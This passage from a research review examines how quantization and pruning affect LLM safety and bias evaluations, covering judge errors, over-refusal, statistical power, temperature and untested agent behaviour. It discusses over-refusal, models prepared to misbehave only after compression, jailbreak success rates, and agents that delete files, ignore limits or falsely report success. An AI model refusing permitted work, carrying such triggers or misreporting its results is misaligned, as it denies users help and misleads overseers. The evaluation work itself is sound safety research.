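Kadadekar's judge had to label each answer to a harmful request as either refusal or compliance, with no category for gibberish. This matters most for the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which had the two largest safety losses in the study. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* attributes these versions' oddly improved quality scores to degenerate, repetitive output.

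These two models therefore seem to have been damaged overall, so they are poor examples of a model that stays capable but stops refusing. A better quality test might have detected the damage. The finding doesn't account for the other seven "hidden dangers", most of which had smaller losses.

Phrase matching also counts gibberish as compliance, and the jailbreak tests in Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* relied on it.

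Classifiers that look only for harm make the opposite error, because they count a model as safe when it is too incoherent to do much harm. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at the highest temperature it tested, and suggests that incoherent answers may be the reason. Very low precision can have a similar effect. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a 2-bit version of Qwen3 8B got stuck in loops in 94.6% of its outputs at temperature 0.

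The remedy is to report refusals, compliance and incoherent answers separately, as Elluru and colleagues did for their vision-language model. This shows whether lost refusals turned into harmful answers or into gibberish.

### Multiple-choice tests and over-refusal

Multiple-choice safety tests don't measure refusal, as the SafetyBench result for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B showed. Their results also depend on how researchers read the model's answers. When researchers ask the model to answer with a letter, some of its responses may not clearly match an option. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, note that researchers often drop such responses or count them as refusals. If compression makes unclear responses more common, either practice can make safety appear to change when it hasn't.

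Hua and colleagues avoid the problem by computing how likely the model is to write each option:

score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k)^(1/k)

Here p_1 to p_k are the probabilities of the option's k tokens, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would write. On the bias test BBQ, the method gave almost no probability to the option "unknown", although chat models in other studies usually pick it when they write their answer.

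Over-refusal is easier to measure, but many studies leave it out. Kaya's 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B refused more jailbreaks than the original, but also more harmless requests worded like them. The 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B refused fewer of these harmless requests than the original (12.4% versus 21.0%) and fulfilled more jailbreaks, though the 3.8-point rise in fulfilled jailbreaks was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Judged only on harmful requests, Llama seems to have become safer and Qwen less safe, but both may mainly have changed how cautious they are.

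Tests of bias have the same problem, because a model can score well by answering "unknown" to every question. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) therefore measures appropriate and unnecessary abstentions separately.

| Measurement error | Effect on the result | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Missing refusals in new wording | Refusals seem to fall | Compression removes safety |
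| Counting gibberish as harm | Harm seems to rise | Compression removes safety |
| Counting gibberish as safe | Harm seems to fall | Safety stays intact or improves |
| Missing harm in answers that stop early | A rise in harm looks smaller | Safety stays intact |
| Leaving out harmless requests | Extra caution looks like better judgement | Safety improves |
| Using multiple-choice questions instead of requests | Lost knowledge looks like lost safety, or kept knowledge hides lost refusals | Either of these views |

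The first two errors can also make it seem that safety structure survives but stops working. If researchers mistake reworded refusals for compliance and then find the refusal direction intact, they will try to explain why the direction no longer produces refusals, when it may still produce them.

### How many prompts a test needs

Even a perfect judge can't make up for too few prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 100 harmful requests before compression and 80% of another 100 afterwards. The standard error of the difference is

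√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±10 points. The measured loss is 10 points, but the true loss could be anything from almost nothing to about 20. If the true loss is 10 points, a test of this size has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 prompts per version. For a loss of 3 points, from 90% to 87%, it takes nearly 1,800.

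Small tests can give erratic results. In Chimeraforge's tests of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one kind of jailbreak succeeded 6.7% of the time at about 5 bits, never at 4 bits and 33.3% of the time at about 3 bits. These percentages fit a test of 30 prompts, in which the apparent improvement from 5 bits to 4 would be a difference of only two answers and could easily be chance. But the jump to ten successes at about 3 bits is hard to attribute to chance.

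Giving both versions the same prompts makes a test more precise. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and with shared prompts this variation largely cancels out. Only the prompts on which the two versions differ carry information about the change. Let b be the number that the original refused and the compressed model answered, and c the number that changed the other way. With n prompts,

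difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In each row below, the model refuses 90 of 100 requests before compression and 80 afterwards.

| Refused, then answered | Answered, then refused | Approximate 95% interval around the 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | ±9.8 points |
| 12 | 2 | ±7.1 points |
| 10 | 0 | ±5.9 points |

The first row shows what to expect if the two versions' answers are unrelated, and its interval is the same as if each version had been given different prompts. The more often the versions agree, the narrower the interval.

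In Kaya's test of 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13 after 4-bit quantization, so its compliance rate fell by 10.3 percentage points. The formula gives an interval of about ±3.9 points for this drop. Comparing only the two overall rates would give ±6.7 points, and narrowing that to ±3.9 would take about three times as many prompts.

However, individual changes in the judge's verdict are not evidence of damage, because they also occur between runs of the same model. Kaya sampled answers twice from each uncompressed model, and the verdict differed between the two runs on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen 2.5 3B and 18.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. It differed only slightly more often between an uncompressed run and a 4-bit run, on 18.1% and 19.4% of prompts respectively. The evidence of damage is that the changes go mostly in one direction. An 8-bit version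 is a useful comparison because its changes nearly cancelled out in Kaya's tests.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that safety stayed the same. Kaya called two versions of a model equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between them lay entirely within 5 points of zero. With a forced opening, Llama 3.2 3B passed this test when the judge supplied the labels (−3.0 to +3.0). It failed with the smaller set of human labels (−9.1 to +10.7), although the estimated change was only 0.7 points.

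Testing many versions also produces false alarms. If a researcher compares 45 unharmed versions with their originals at the usual 5% threshold, about two will differ significantly by chance. Retesting the worst-scoring versions on new prompts is a simple check. In Kaya's tests, Qwen3 4B at 4 bits was 10 points more compliant than the original on the first 200 jailbreaks, but only 3.8 points more compliant on the next 400.

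### Temperature and repeated answers

Most of these tests take one answer per prompt at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Many deployed models choose tokens partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and comply on another try. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B's decisions flipped at a rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

Prasad and Pal tested whether temperature and quantization worsen each other's effects on safety. They ran nine chat models from six families at full precision, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected 2,000 answers for each of the 161 combinations, about 322,000 in total, and a panel of six judge models labelled them.

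At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3 3B, the least safe model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models. At temperature 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of flipped decisions reached 53.0%, although average attack success changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

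This is good evidence against the idea that 4-bit AWQ generally removes safety, and it makes Kadadekar's large AWQ losses look less typical. It also means that an average can hide a practical risk. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In part of their work on Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues generated 49 answers per request under different sampling settings. An attack success rate that counts any harmful answer among 49 isn't comparable with one based on a single answer, because a model that answers a harmful request 2% of the time has a 63% chance of answering it at least once in 49 tries.

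### Social bias after compression

BBQ tests how a model treats social groups when it answers a question, which refusal tests don't measure. A question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown".

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 such questions to three chat models at five levels of precision, asking each question five times. Among the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer, they counted those on which the quantized model chose it at least once.

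| Model | Newly biased at 8 bits (%) | At 4 bits (%) | At 3 bits (%) | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits (%) | At 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 83.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 27.5 |

This way of counting can exaggerate the harm. A question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only stay the same or get worse, so random variation alone would produce some "new" bias. The 8-bit results suggest that random variation accounts for less than one question in 100, so the changes at 4 and 3 bits are probably real. But some answers also improved at 3 bits. Among questions that had usually drawn the stereotyped answer, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6%.

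Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the models lose the ability to withhold judgement and fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. Their averages support the first claim better than the second. From full precision to 3 bits, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Answers naming the person who doesn't fit the stereotype must therefore have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Both kinds of answer rose by almost the same amount, as they would if the models had started guessing.

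Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, ran a similar experiment with pruning. These are their results for Wanda.

| Model | Rise in perplexity at 50% sparsity (%) | Stereotyped answers: original → 50% → 70% sparsity (%) | Newly biased questions: 50% → 70% sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.5 | 6.5 → 6.5 → 33.2 | 1.3 → 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 28.2 → 51.9 → 40.5 | 41.1 → 55.0 |
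| Phi-3.5 mini | 27.6 | 14.9 → 14.4 → 38.1 | 7.9 → 47.8 |

Guessing at random among the three options would give 33.3% stereotyped answers. At 70% sparsity, Gemma chose the three options almost equally often, and the other two models' shares of stereotyped answers weren't far above chance. Much of what looks like new bias at that sparsity may therefore be lost ability. Removing weights at random also brought the share of stereotyped answers to about 33%, while perplexity rose into the tens of thousands or higher.

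At 50% sparsity, Mistral chose the stereotyped answer more than half the time, well above chance, while its perplexity hardly changed. This is a strong example of a harm that perplexity does not detect. Rath and Maliakkal go further and argue that the pruning methods that best preserve fluency damage safety the most, but at 50% sparsity only Mistral fits that claim. In Phi-3.5 mini, Wanda left the bias score almost unchanged, whereas magnitude pruning, a cruder method, moved it to roughly chance level.

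Hua and colleagues found less of a trend when they tested ten models and 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of bias questions. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, even where the average score did not change significantly. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. To test whether the average scores had changed, they repeatedly swapped the original and quantized answers at random and checked how often this produced a difference as large as the real one. After they corrected for multiple tests, 11.4% of the comparisons were significant, and bias was about as likely to fall as to rise.

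Average bias can stay the same after compression even when bias against particular groups gets worse. In Hua and colleagues' results, bias against some groups rose by up to 18.6% while bias against others fell by up to 14.1%. These are the extremes of a very large number of comparisons, so the true changes may be smaller. A developer would still have to examine each group separately to find such changes.

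All these results come mainly from tests in which models choose between fixed options. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) had models write freely, for example by continuing an article that opens with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen3.6 27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers, and Gemma 4 31B did so in 63.4%. Quantization down to 4.0 bits per weight changed these rates by less than 5 percentage points. In four versions with 2.8 bits per weight or fewer, the rates fell by 25 to 54 points.

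Two of those four versions only repeated the opening they had been given in 26% and 53% of their answers. Ferrara counted these repeats separately because a judge can mistake them for agreement with the stereotype. The other two kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often, by 20 and 17 points, though a second judge put the 17-point rise at only 5. Both models' scores on standard tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias worsened by less than 8 points, so those tests would have given only a weak hint of the change in the models' writing.

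### What developers test and what remains untested

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (August 2026), Ferrara writes that the evaluations published with an open model usually describe its full-precision version. The results are then assumed to hold for compressed versions, which, Ferrara says, developers rarely check again. Ferrara describes general practice and doesn't count developers' reports, so some developers may do more. As Kaya points out, other people also make many of the compressed copies, often with a single command, and the original developer may never see them.

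Testing one 4-bit version of a model does not show that other 4-bit versions are safe. Ferrara measured two files labelled "3-bit" and found that they stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. The software that runs the model can also affect safety. Xu and colleagues found that a standard 8-bit format for the KV cache reversed 30.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals, about 150 times the rate in their simulation of ordinary 8-bit rounding. A safety test therefore has to use the same file, prompt format and software that users will use. Testing only the full-precision version would also miss the models mentioned earlier that were deliberately prepared to misbehave only after compression.

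The evidence on honesty is thin. Kadadekar included TruthfulQA, but it mostly tests knowledge, since a model can repeat a common misconception without meaning to deceive. It doesn't measure whether a compressed model admits mistakes, invents results or hides that it has failed at a task. Kadadekar's two judges also agreed less on TruthfulQA than on any other test, at 73.8%.

Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested models working as agents, with access to files, email or other tools. An agent can refuse every harmful request and still delete the wrong files or ignore a limit on what it may do. Researchers could give the original and compressed models the same tasks in a simulated workplace, then count unauthorized actions and false reports of success separately from ordinary failures.

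Kadadekar also did not test long conversations, leaks of private data or languages other than English. Kadadekar and Kaya both used small models. Ferrara's results for models of around 30 billion parameters cover stereotypes and include only a few tests of refusal, so they provide little evidence about whether larger compressed models resist determined attacks.
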